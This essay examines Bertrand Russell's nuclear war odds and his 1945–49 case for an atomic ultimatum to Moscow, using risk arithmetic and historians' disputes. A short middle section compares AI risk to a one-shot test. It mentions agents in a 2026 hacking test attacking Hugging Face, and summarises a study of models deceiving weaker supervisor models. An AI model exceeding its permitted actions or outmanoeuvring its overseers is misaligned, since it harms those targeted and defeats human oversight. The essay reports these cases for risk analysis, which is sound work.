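Russell's argument for expecting war in the long run was better than the odds he gave. In a popular version, usually attributed to him without a date or source, a man can walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes but not for two hundred years. Russell made the argument more precisely in *Has Man a Future?*. The United States used radar to detect Soviet bombers and missiles, and a warning sent American bombers towards Russia at once. Operators had mistaken wild birds, and at least once the moon, for missiles. So far somebody had always noticed the mistake in time and recalled the bombers. Russell wrote that an unintended war was "not very probable" in any given month but became "almost a certainty" over the years of cold war.

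The arithmetic is simple. If the chance of catastrophe in one year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*. If the risk is the same every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 1 per cent a year, this gives about 55 per cent over eighty years.

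The formula can also be used to find the yearly risk implied by a long-term forecast. Odds of three to one against survival mean a 25 per cent chance of lasting the thirty-seven years from 1963 to 2000. This corresponds to a constant yearly risk of about 3.7 per cent, since 0.963 to the power of 37 is roughly 0.25.

| Yearly risk | Chance of catastrophe in 80 years | Chance of none from 1963 to 2026 |
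|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 94% |
| 1% | 55% | 53% |
| 3.7% (Russell's odds) | 95% | 9% |

For catastrophe to be "almost a certainty", as Russell claimed, the yearly risk must stay above some minimum, or at least fall very slowly. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls steadily, halving every ten years, the total chance of catastrophe levels off at about 14 per cent, because the later years add almost nothing. Even a low minimum would be enough, given enough time. At a steady 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years is 63 per cent.

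Russell thought catastrophe nearly certain only so long as governments kept to instant retaliation, and he offered this forecast as a reason to disarm. He did not expect that governments might keep the bombs and still become safer. Lackey thinks they did, because brinkmanship peaked over Cuba in 1962 and by the late 1960s each side could strike back after an attack, which reduced the advantage of going first. There is a decent case that the yearly risk fell after 1962, but nobody can show that it halved every decade, and the number of nuclear states has grown since then.

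### What survival proves

We can use the last column of the table to estimate roughly how survival so far should change our view of the yearly risk. Imagine someone in 1963 who thought yearly risks of 3.7 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely. By 2026 that person should favour the lower figure by about ten to one, because survival until then was about ten times as likely at that rate. If the choice were between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the same sixty-three years would favour the lower figure by less than two to one. Survival is therefore fair evidence against Russell's odds, but poor evidence that the world was ever safe. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012) compares deterrence to Russian roulette. A player with one or two bullets in the gun will probably live, but it is still unwise to play.

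However, Russell's odds were about extinction, which nobody would survive to observe. People looking back on their history always find that they survived, whether the danger was large or small, so perhaps their survival is no evidence of how large it was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this effect can lead people to underestimate the risks of disasters that would have wiped them out. An example from the philosopher John Leslie suggests that survival can still be evidence. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. He could not be wondering why if they had hit him, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

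This dispute matters less for nuclear weapons than it seems to. Even the worst famine estimates leave many survivors, who would know that there had been a war. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore real evidence about how often such wars happen, though it is much weaker evidence about how often one would kill everybody.

### The near misses

Near misses add some detail to this record. The philosopher Ray Perkins describes several in *Accidental Nuclear War and Russell's "Early Warning"* (Perkins, 2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, which draws heavily on declassified American files:

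- **Goldsboro, North Carolina, 23 January 1961.** A B-52 bomber broke up in the air with two four-megaton bombs on board. One came down by parachute, and the impact sent a signal to detonate it. Two of its three safety mechanisms failed.
- **Thule, Greenland, November 1961.** During a crisis over Berlin, a faulty telephone switch cut the American bomber command off from its early-warning station. Hundreds of aircraft prepared for take-off, until bombers already in the air near Thule reported no sign of an attack.
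- **Colorado, 3 June 1980.** Computers showed a Soviet attack, and an aide woke the president's national security adviser at 2.30 a.m. to report 2,200 missiles on their way. The cause was a defective chip worth 46 cents.
- **Russia, 25 January 1995.** Radar operators took a Norwegian weather rocket for an American missile heading for Moscow. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was already active when, eight minutes into a twelve-minute limit, they saw that the rocket was flying away.

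Goldsboro posed a different danger from the other three incidents. An accidental explosion there would have been terrible, but it could have started a war only if someone had mistaken it for an attack. Russell had false alarms in mind, and Perkins thinks these ones show that his warnings were "wholly justified at the time".

Whether they do depends on why nothing worse happened. Weiner (2023) describes two readings. The usual one is that deterrence fails "safe", meaning that the safeguards work and people stay calm and choose not to launch. The other, which the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas defends, is that the world was lucky. Some of the men in charge came to agree with Pelopidas, at least in part. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense during the Cuban crisis, said that Kennedy and Khrushchev had been "lucky as well as wise". General Lee Butler, who took over the American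 bomber and missile command in 1991, credited skill, luck and divine intervention, and suspected that divine intervention played the largest part.

The cases support different conclusions. In November 1961 a second source of information corrected the first, as a good safeguard should. But this safeguard was also dangerous. In January 1968 a B-52 monitoring the Thule station caught fire and crashed with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium over three square miles. The Americans then stopped keeping armed bombers in the air.

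The yearly risk of war from false alarms is the number of alarms a year multiplied by the chance that any one of them leads to war. The files give some idea of how often alarms happen but hardly any of that chance, so a count of alarms cannot settle the risk. Suppose there are two serious alarms a decade. If one in fifty would lead to war, the risk is 0.4 per cent a year, or about 27 per cent over eighty years. If one in five hundred would, the risk over eighty years is about 3 per cent.

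### A risk taken once

The Manhattan Project also faced a very different kind of risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reactions would spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon worked out that this would not happen.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a full calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first test. A nuclear fire can spread through the air only if the reactions release energy faster than the hot air loses it. The physicists assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than they had reason to expect. Even then, the air lost energy as radiation faster than the reactions supplied it, whatever the temperature. They admitted that their argument was complex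 and rested on thin experimental evidence, and they wanted more work done.

The formula for repeated risk does not apply to the possibility that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a chance. Even if the chance had been three in a million, a hundred identical tests would not have raised the total to three in ten thousand, because the probability reflected the physicists' uncertainty about whether air burns under those conditions. If it didn't burn in the first test, it wouldn't burn in the other ninety-nine.

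It also had to cover the chance that they had made a mistake. Bomb designers made one with the Bravo test, which far exceeded its planned yield because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion.

### Which kind of risk AI is

Misuse of AI looks like Russell's repeated risk. Every year some people will want to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and even a small yearly chance that one of them succeeds adds up, unless defences improve quickly enough to reduce it. Gradual loss of human influence doesn't fit either pattern, since there is no separate event each year that people might not survive.

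Loss of control over AI resembles the first atomic test in that the first system able to take power from people might do so, leaving no second attempt. But developers keep replacing the system, and one model's good behavior is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Each release is therefore partly a new first test, carried out without the knowledge needed to calculate the risk.

Physicists could do the ignition calculation because it involved one mechanism, they knew most of the physics, and they only had to compare energy gained with energy lost. When they were unsure of a number, they could use a very pessimistic one. AI researchers have no equation that predicts a system's aims from its training, and no agreed worst case to put into one. OpenAI designed its own version of the hacking test in July 2026 and still did not foresee that the agents would attack Hugging Face.

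The nearest attempt is probably *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues. They had AI models play games in which one model tries to deceive or outmanoeuvre its supervisor, another model, and measured how the results changed with the gap in ability. They then considered a supervisor so much weaker that it would score about one point in eleven at chess, and estimated that it would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game and 9 to 14 per cent of the time in three others. These results are useful, but turning them into a probability of catastrophe would require knowing how closely real supervision resembles the games and what a system would do after it won.

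### What experts estimate

Without a way to calculate the risk from AI, people ask experts to estimate it. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Grace and colleagues asked other researchers how likely the same outcome was to result specifically from human inability to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the wording of the questions probably affected the answers. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and people who are good at building AI may not be good at forecasting.

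The Forecasting Research Institute used a more elaborate method in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts on various risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting short-range political and economic questions. Over several months, participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and revised them. Because nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The median forecast for the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among specialists in AI risk and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap.

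Both exercises came before the AI agents of 2026, so the participants might well answer differently now. Their figures are more useful than Russell's odds because they show how much informed people disagree, but they are no more grounded in a model of how the catastrophe would happen than his were.

### Bailey's objection

In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Bailey (2023) criticizes the open letter of March 2023 that Elon Musk and many others signed. He argues that people are terrible at foresight, "especially apocalyptic foresight", and that readers should therefore be skeptical of warnings about AI. He opens with Russell's odds from Playboy and then gives three other forecasts. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s, and S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian forecast that three-quarters of animal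 species would vanish before 2000. The geologist Colin Campbell thought that oil production would peak around 2022, with consequences that might include human extinction.

Russell is a weak example for this purpose because he gave survival a 25 per cent chance, and events with that probability happen often. A correct forecast of human extinction also could never appear on Bailey's list, because no one would be alive to compile it. This second defence doesn't help Ehrlich or Ripley, because the disasters they predicted would have left many survivors.

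Bailey also picks only failed warnings. Including Russell's own 1945 forecasts or the Franck Report would weaken Bailey's case, as would including General Groves, who expected the Soviet bomb to take longer than it did. Some of Russell's admirers would add that warnings can prevent what they predict. Thompson believed that public outrage was the true deterrent against using the bomb, and Perkins credits Russell with considerable influence in slowing the arms race. This may be true, but anyone whose warning failed can say the same, and the claim is very hard to check.

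Bailey is partly right. Thompson noted in 1986 that what Russell thought nearly certain had not happened in thirty years, then made much the same forecast for the next thirty, which ended in 2016. People who are frightened of something do tend to postpone the predicted date rather than lower the odds, and an alarming number with no method behind it should be discounted, whether it concerns bombs or AI. But the discount would have to be enormous to justify ignoring AI. Dividing the surveyed researchers' 5 per cent by ten still leaves a one in two hundred chance of existential catastrophe.

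### Whether AI could lower the total

Some people who fear nuclear war argue that slowing AI down is the dangerous choice. They say that nuclear risk adds up every year and human politics has not removed it, but that a superintelligence might, by predicting crises better or proposing settlements that no government could devise. On this view, taking a single risk on AI could be safer than running a smaller risk of nuclear war every year indefinitely.

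Suppose that nuclear weapons carry a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of existential catastrophe, and that AI, if it goes well, would remove this risk entirely. By the formula, the nuclear risk over eighty years is about 8 per cent, so building AI would lower the overall risk if AI's own risk were below that. But 0.1 per cent a year is a high estimate, because the case that a nuclear war would kill everyone is weak. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 were 0.55 per cent among the experts and 0.074 per cent among the superforecasters. Both groups thought extinction from AI was about five times more likely. The case for building AI to reduce nuclear risk is stronger if the aim is to prevent mass death of any kind, because the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

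AI might also fail to remove the nuclear danger, or make it worse if governments give it a role in the chain of command. Building AI later is usually an option too. If the nuclear risk is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten years means accepting about one percentage point of nuclear risk. If developers could use those ten years to cut the risk from AI by more than that, the delay would be worth it even to someone who accepted everything else in the argument.

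## Russell's case for threatening war, 1945 to 1949

In the late 1940s Russell wanted the West to risk an immediate war to avoid a worse one later. He expected the Soviet Union to have atomic bombs within a few years, and the two sides to fight sooner or later once both had them. He thought that while only the United States had the bomb, the West should demand that Moscow accept international control of atomic energy and be ready to fight if Moscow refused.

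Russell argued for threatening war in magazines, lectures and private letters, but not consistently. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, found more than a dozen public statements about Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. Some contain an ultimatum and others only call for strong defences, so scholars still disagree about whether he advocated preventive war, which is a war that a state starts because it expects a later one to be worse, even though no attack is imminent.

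### From a confederation to an ultimatum

On 1 September 1945 Russell told his friend Gamel Brenan that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and used the atomic bomb to set up a world empire. He called this "a thing which I should not dream of advocating" and added that it would not happen. The next day Russell (1945) wrote to Dora Sanger that he had never felt so gloomy, even in 1940, because everything pointed to a war with atomic bombs on both sides. By the start of October he had sent the New Statesman a letter comparing Russia with Nazi Germany. The magazine's editor, Kingsley Martin (1945), advised against printing it as it stood, because Russell seemed to be "opening an anti-Bolshevik crusade of the old type".

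On 20 October Russell published "Humanity's Last Chance" in the popular magazine Cavalcade. He proposed a confederation of nations under American leadership, which would press the Soviet Union to join. If Moscow still refused after time to think it over, war would be justified. "A casus belli would not be difficult to find," he wrote, meaning a ground for war. Lackey complains that Russell refers to conditions for a justifiable war without ever listing them, but Perkins finds four in the article:

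- The state in question refuses to join, and nobody can persuade it peacefully.
- The confederation can win without exhausting itself.
- The world government is democratic.
- The purpose of the war is a system that makes further wars less likely.

Perkins is right that Russell set conditions, but Russell's remark about the ease of finding a casus belli suggests that he did not expect them to restrain anyone much. He admitted near the end that the plan was Utopian, since the United States would have to give up sovereignty too. As a fallback, he suggested that America keep its monopoly for the time being and protect any country that allied with it and agreed not to make bombs. Perkins points out that this anticipated NATO by four years.

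Russell later explained his policy as a response to the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, the American scheme for international control. The Cavalcade article appeared about ten months earlier, so the rejection can't have given him the idea, but it did make him more insistent. In the summer of 1946 he argued that yielding to Moscow, as Britain and France had yielded to Hitler, would bring ever larger demands until one of them started a war anyway. Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, quotes an April 1947 speech to the Lords in which Russell expressed "very grave doubts" about reaching an agreement. Without one, he said, the question would be "what degree of coercion it would be right and proper to apply".

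He set out the reasoning most fully that year in a pamphlet, *Towards World Government*. It ends with ten propositions, which he called "as simple and as unescapable as a mathematical demonstration". He argued that mankind could not long survive scientific warfare unless a single government held the worst weapons. The first step was international control of atomic energy, which America had proposed and Russia had resisted. If many nations joined in diplomatic pressure and it worked, world government might come peacefully and gradually. If it failed, war was inevitable, and would do less damage if it came soon.

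Russell also lectured along these lines in the Netherlands and Belgium that autumn. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes* (1947), he expected Russia to make demands in China, Persia, Greece and perhaps North Africa once it had a store of atomic bombs. He thought America would resent these demands, probably enough to risk war.

He was bluntest on 3 December 1947, at the Royal Empire Society in London. Harold Nicolson (1947) described the speech in *Marginal Comment*, in The Spectator. Russell said that once several nations had thrown enough atomic bombs at one another, radioactive clouds would kill nearly everyone except perhaps some Patagonians and Eskimos. The only escape was a world government, which he thought could come about by consent, by compulsion, or through a union of right-minded nations. The great powers would veto the first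 and the second would mean a third world war, so the right-minded nations must form their union. Nicolson willingly accepted the argument until Russell proposed that the union tell all other nations to join or face war, which brought compulsion back in. Russell saw that some of the liberals in the audience were shocked, and told them he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". If it did not, he said, the world might survive the war that followed, provided the West acted soon.

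### Russell's doubts in 1948

In a January 1948 article, Russell still thought it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. But he had been less confident in a private letter to Albert Einstein in November 1947, nine days before the Royal Empire Society speech. He wrote that the only hope of peace was to frighten Russia, and that it was a slender hope.

In February 1948 Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and at the end of March Soviet forces began to interfere with traffic into Berlin. Russell's public doubts grew. Early in March he repeated his call to threaten war but gave "no opinion" on whether the threat would work. In April, in the magazine Horizon, he listed six ways the conflict might end and ranked the four he took seriously. The best was a division of the world into two zones that left each other alone. Second was an early war won by America, and third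 was a Russian victory. He ranked a draw last because both sides would then prepare for another war, and he preferred a Communist world empire to an endless series of atomic wars.

Russell (1948) went further in *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948* than he ever did in public. Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, had sent him a paper calling for compulsory inspection. Russell agreed with its assumptions and pointed out that forcing inspectors on the Soviet Union would legally be an act of war. He then passed on professional strategists' view that in a few years the West would be in a better position and Russia would still have no atomic bomb. For the present, they had told him, neither bombs nor air power could stop the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe as far as the Straits of Dover. The first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach.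 Russell expected the occupiers to send nearly all educated people to labour camps, and thought the region might be lost to civilisation for centuries. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote. He did not expect the Russians to yield without a war, though he hoped he was wrong.

Six months later, on 20 November, he spoke at Westminster School in London, at a conference of the New Commonwealth, a movement for world government. In the talk itself he advised the West to strengthen its alliance and hope that Moscow would see it could not win a war. Then someone asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war. Russell replied that there were three alternatives if "the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in":

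- war before Russia had atomic bombs, which the West would win fairly quickly;
- war after Russia had them, which the West would also win, but only after frightful slaughter;
- submission.

Russell dismissed submission as unthinkable, and an early war seemed to him clearly better than a later one. Nigel Lawson, a pupil at the school who later became Chancellor of the Exchequer, remembered the speech half a century afterwards as a case, on strictly humanitarian grounds, for an American nuclear attack. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR*, objects that Lawson had forgotten the "if", since Russell's argument applied only if Russian policy continued. Russell asked for the words about Russian policy to be put in italics before the text was printed. In the talk he had also described a fourth possibility, in which the policy changed and there was no war. Lawson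 answered that Russell expected the policy to continue. This is a fair reply, because if Russell did expect that, he had told his audience a good deal about what he would do by ranking an early war first.

Perkins points to a less noticed passage of the talk, in which Russell said that the Western alliance "must impose itself upon the whole world". This could mean conquest, or it could mean pressure and persuasion, since Russell went on to say that the West could re-educate Russia in about thirty years, starting with the schools. Perkins prefers the peaceful reading and remarks that Soviet reform took about that long.

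Russell repeated the ultimatum in an article dated 3 September 1949, urging the West to insist on international control "even to the point of war, if necessary", while it could. The Soviet Union had tested its bomb five days earlier, so there could no longer be a one-sided atomic war. Russell didn't turn conciliatory at once, and in 1950 he still thought war better than Soviet rule over the whole world. In *Safety and survival* (1996), R. V. Jones, who had worked in British intelligence, dates Russell's change of mind to the news that the Russians had a hydrogen bomb as well.

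### The argument in numbers

Lackey regards the reasoning behind all this as utilitarian, which means that it judges a policy by the total good and harm it produces. Its premises are roughly these:

1. The American monopoly will last only a few years.
2. After that, a war with atomic bombs on both sides is likely.
3. A threat made during the monopoly will probably persuade Moscow to accept international control.
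4. If Moscow refuses, the West can fight a one-sided war that kills far fewer people than the later one would.

Russell therefore concluded that the West should threaten war while it could. Anyone with a temporary lead in a dangerous technology, including AI, could make the same form of argument.

To compare the two policies, multiply the deaths in each war by the chance that the war happens. The result is called the expected number of deaths. Threatening is the better policy if:

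chance of refusal × deaths in an early war < chance of a later war × deaths in that war

Blitz notes that Russell later put the odds of war at six to four, but the figures below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Chance of refusal | Deaths in early war | Chance of later war | Deaths in later war | Expected deaths if the West threatens | Expected deaths if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
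| 30% | 20 million | 50% | 500 million | 6 million | 250 million |
| 30% | 20 million | 1% | 500 million | 6 million | 5 million |
| 100% | 20 million | 50% | 500 million | 20 million | 250 million |
| 80% | 100 million | 10% | 500 million | 80 million | 50 million |

Threatening war leads to far fewer expected deaths in the first row, but more in the second, where a later war is very unlikely. With a 30 per cent chance of refusal and 20 million deaths in an early war, the two policies have equal expected deaths when the chance of a later war is 1.2 per cent, or about one in 6,600 per year over eighty years. Few people who know the history of false alarms would put the risk that low, so a critic has to challenge a different part of the argument.

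The third row is disturbing because the threat still comes out far ahead even though Moscow is certain to refuse and the West is certain to fight. Premise 3 therefore does not affect the verdict, provided the early war is small enough compared with the later one. Russell's letter to Marseille fits this pattern, since he no longer expected Moscow to give way but still thought the war worth fighting.

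The sums also assume that a successful threat, or a victory, would remove the later danger altogether. That would have required the winners to stop every country, including a defeated and resentful Russia, from ever building atomic bombs. NSC-68, an American policy paper of April 1950 which Blitz quotes, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union partly because it would be hard to create a satisfactory international order afterwards. An ultimatum might have left less bitterness than a surprise attack, but the winners would have faced much the same task. If war or a threat had cut the chance of a later war only from 50 per cent to 40 per cent, it would have reduced expected deaths by 50 million, not 250 million.

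### How small an early war would have been

The estimate of 20 million deaths depends on a quick Western victory, and the United States did not have the means for one. By Lackey's figures, it had two atomic bombs at the end of the war with Japan, nine a year later, thirteen the year after that, and at most fifty in 1948. It might also have failed to deliver them. In exercises in 1947, nearly half the American strategic bomber force failed to get off the ground. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, no bomber completed its mission as planned. In 1949 the military's Harmon report concluded that even a hundred accurately placed bombs could not cripple the Red Army's ability to move west.

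Lackey concludes that a war in 1948 would have massacred innocent people in Russia and ended with Soviet troops occupying all of continental Western Europe. He suspects that Stalin might have sent them in as soon as he received the ultimatum.

The size of the stockpile was one of the best-kept secrets of the period, so Russell could not have known it, but Lackey criticizes him for not allowing for his ignorance. In May, Russell had written to Marseille that, according to the best experts, atomic bombs could not keep the Red Army out of Western Europe. In November, he told an audience at Westminster School that victory would be fairly swift. When a listener asked how he knew the war would be short, he replied that "some people who knew" had told him atomic bombs would quickly defeat the Russian war effort. This is hard to reconcile with his letter. He may have received new advice in between,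 or he may have meant only that America would win in the end. Either way, he had heard the main military objection to his policy and did not share it with his listeners.

In the last row of the table, Moscow is likely to refuse, and the war is closer to the one described in the letter, with Western Europe invaded and later reconquered. The threat is then worth making only if the chance of a later war is above 16 per cent, compared with little more than 1 per cent when the early war is smaller and Moscow is more likely to give way. Someone as pessimistic as Russell would still have thought the threat worth making.

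### Whether Moscow would have given way

Perkins (1996), in *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, thinks Russell had good reasons to expect the Soviet Union to agree. The war had devastated the country and its army was demobilising. Only the West had the bomb, and everyone had seen what it did to Japan. Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, objects that Russell had very little information about how Soviet leaders would react to such a threat, and that people who lack information aren't entitled to proceed as if they had it.

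George Kennan, an American diplomat who knew Russia well, had already given a reason to expect refusal. In a 1947 Foreign Affairs article signed "X", he argued for containment, a patient and firm resistance to Soviet expansion. He wrote that Soviet leaders believed history was on their side, so their ideology did not require them to hurry, and they could retreat when they met resistance. But they also cared about prestige, and Kennan warned that "tactless and threatening gestures" could make them unable to yield even if they thought yielding was sensible. He wanted Western demands to leave them room to comply without humiliation.

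If Kennan was right, the threat itself would have raised the chance of refusal, so the West could not treat that chance as fixed when deciding whether to threaten. Patient containment might also have lowered the chance of a later war, so Russell left out the most promising policy when he compared threatening with simply waiting. By November 1948 his own advice at Westminster School, to build up the alliance and hope, was close to containment. Blitz, who is generally sympathetic to Russell, finds no sign that he ever engaged with Kennan's argument and counts this as a weakness.

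The threat also had to be credible. Nicolson had once written a novel in which a peaceful country with a monopoly of the atomic bomb imposed peace on the world. By 1947 he had given up the idea, partly because a peaceful country would have scruples about using the bomb and everyone else would know it. Americans' guilt about Hiroshima strengthened this objection. Lackey thinks Stalin would have believed an American threat only if President Truman had committed himself to it publicly and irrevocably. Kennan's warning applies most strongly to such a threat, because a more public demand is more humiliating to accept.

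One defence of such a threat comes from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued, against a common assumption, that it can be right to threaten something it would be wrong to do. An effective threat may do enough good to justify making it, even if carrying it out would do more harm than good. On this view, a government could be right to threaten an atomic war that it should never fight. Hare did not discuss Russell, but Blitz applies the idea to him.

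Lackey's point about belief limits this defence. If the government privately intends not to fight, it is bluffing, and the other side may guess that. If it commits itself irrevocably to fighting, it has resolved to do what would be wrong. Lackey calls this a choice between "ineffective bluffs" and "murderous commitments". Hare's argument can excuse a bluff that works, but Russell was not proposing a bluff. He thought the war itself would be worth fighting, and that judgement depends on the estimates of deaths and probabilities.

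### Einstein's alternative

Einstein wanted a world government as much as Russell did but disagreed with him about how to treat the Soviet Union. In the Atlantic Monthly of November 1947, he proposed that other countries invite the Russians to join one, without giving them an ultimatum. If the Russians declined, the other countries should go ahead without them but design it so that Russia could join later.

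Russell and Einstein argued about this by letter in the same month. Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which campaigned against nuclear weapons, and he offered to reprint one of Russell's articles as a pamphlet if Russell would change some passages. Blitz found the marked copy in the Russell archives. Russell had written that Moscow seemed to foresee a time when it could win an atomic war. Einstein replied that publishing this would increase the danger of a preventive war, which already haunted many people in America. He also thought Moscow had understandable reasons to refuse the American plan. Moscow would have to submit to inspection immediately, while the United States chose when to hand over its bombs, and the presence of so many Westerners might threaten the regime's stability at home.

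Russell refused to make the changes. He wrote that trying to conciliate Russia was useless, and that he had been wrong to favour appeasement before 1939 and did not want to repeat the mistake.

Blitz sides with Russell on one point, doubting that Einstein's invitation would have moved governments to surrender much more sovereignty in peacetime. They had created the League of Nations and the United Nations only after world wars. Einstein's plan also had no means of stopping the Soviet bomb, which was less than two years away. Its advantage was that it did not risk an early war. If Moscow was refusing mainly out of fear, as Einstein thought, the plan might also have made a later war less likely, whereas an ultimatum would have confirmed that fear.

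Neither man got the world government he wanted. The world divided into two zones, much like the outcome Russell had ranked first in April 1948 but thought unlikely.

### Threatening war and advocating it

Perkins and Blitz both defend Russell against the charge that he wanted to bomb Moscow, but they do it differently. Perkins separates three positions that people run together as "advocating preventive war":

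- **Unconditional war.** The West ought to attack the Soviet Union now or in the immediate future.
- **An ultimatum with agreement likely.** The West ought to make war unless Moscow gives in to a threat and accepts international controls, and Moscow will probably give in.
- **An ultimatum with agreement unlikely.** The West ought to do the same, although Moscow will probably refuse.

In Perkins's view, Russell never supported unconditional war. From 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly supported an ultimatum that he expected to work, and he supported one that he expected to fail only in the letter to Marseille. Perkins calls that letter harsh and morally offensive, but thinks the earlier position was much less blameworthy because Russell did not believe it would lead to war.

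Blitz prefers to say that Russell never publicly advocated preventive war, because advocating something means wanting it as a goal, and Russell threatened war as a means of getting international control. He likens Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he may face the death penalty if he doesn't confess. The officer wants a confession, whereas a prosecutor who asks for a death sentence after the verdict wants the sentence itself.

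Blitz contrasts Russell with John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, whom he considers a real advocate of preventive war. Life magazine reported von Neumann as saying of the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Moscow could have satisfied Russell by accepting inspection, but von Neumann set no condition it could meet.

Lackey argues that Russell's ultimatum demanded that the Soviet Union give up its national sovereignty, and that a conditional call for war with so large a demand is hardly different from an unconditional one. Perkins answers that Russell's demand was narrower. The Soviet Union would have lost the right to arm itself and make war, but it could have remained socialist.

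If there is a 70 per cent chance that Moscow accepts, an ultimatum carries 6 million expected deaths and an immediate attack 20 million. The ultimatum's advantage shrinks as refusal becomes more likely, and disappears when refusal is certain. Lackey's objection therefore holds only if Moscow was almost certain to refuse, and he doubts that either Russell or Perkins knew much about how Moscow would have reacted.

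By the 1990s Lackey and Perkins were arguing about whether it mattered how likely Russell himself had thought war was. Lackey imagined a serial killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. He argued that the man is no less wicked for thinking such dresses are rare, because they may be in fashion. What matters is the real chance that he will kill someone, and he has a duty to find out what it is. Perkins replied that a killer who is 95 per cent sure of meeting his victim is surely worse than one who would have dropped the plan had he thought the chance that high. He added that Russell, unlike Lackey's killer, ran his risk to prevent a far larger massacre.

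Perkins is more convincing about blame, because people judge someone who expects harm more severely than someone who doesn't. On policy, Lackey has the stronger argument, since a government that follows Russell's advice faces the actual probability of war, whatever Russell believed. Perkins's defence also requires Russell to have been sincerely hopeful until 1948, which the November 1947 letter to Einstein makes doubtful.

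In *Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins later objected that Blitz made the policy sound too mild, as if Moscow risked only a threat, when refusal would have meant war. Blitz, in *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, accepted a change of wording but held that a government should decide separately whether to carry out a threat, because circumstances may have changed. He compared Russell's policy to the American demand that the Taliban stop sheltering al-Qaeda, and preventive war to the invasion of Iraq. The Taliban comparison makes Russell's policy look more defensible than it was, because al-Qaeda had already attacked the United States, while the Soviet Union would have faced war for refusing inspectors.

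Blitz also argues that preventive war was foreign to Russell's thinking, because it assumes a future war is inevitable and Russell did not believe in historical inevitability. But in the seventh proposition of his 1947 pamphlet, Russell wrote that if diplomatic pressure failed, war was inevitable "sooner or later". He advocated an ultimatum, and the war he was willing to fight if it was refused would have been a preventive one. Newspapers that reported his willingness to fight but left out the ultimatum misrepresented him.

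### Denials and the Freeman interview

The Observer reported the Westminster School talk under the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb". A week later Russell wrote to the paper, accurately, that he had not urged immediate war but had urged the democracies to be ready to use force if necessary, and to make this perfectly clear to Russia. He seems not to have been embarrassed by the subject, since he joked in his Nobel lecture in December 1950 that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool of mechanical sharks.

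Russell continued to face the accusation that he had supported preventive war. In a long letter printed in the New Statesman in 1951, he admitted he had once hoped that threats might induce the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. Two years later he told The Nation that the story that he had supported "a preventive atom war" was "a Communist invention", and referred readers to the 1951 letter. Perkins and Blitz both think these denials were essentially true, since Russell was denying that he had called for an unprovoked attack and had openly admitted to the threat.

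His later accounts are harder to defend. In October 1954 the Saturday Review published his letter to Marseille with his permission, which he said he had given without checking what was in it. By then he was campaigning against nuclear war. He explained that he had thought the Russians might yield to a threat, although he had written in the letter that they would not. In 1959 he said he had completely forgotten ever favouring such a policy, and in his autobiography ten years later he mentioned only the letter and the Westminster School talk. In a statement dictated for his publisher, he claimed never to have urged the threat in public, although he had done so at the Royal Empire Society and in several magazines.

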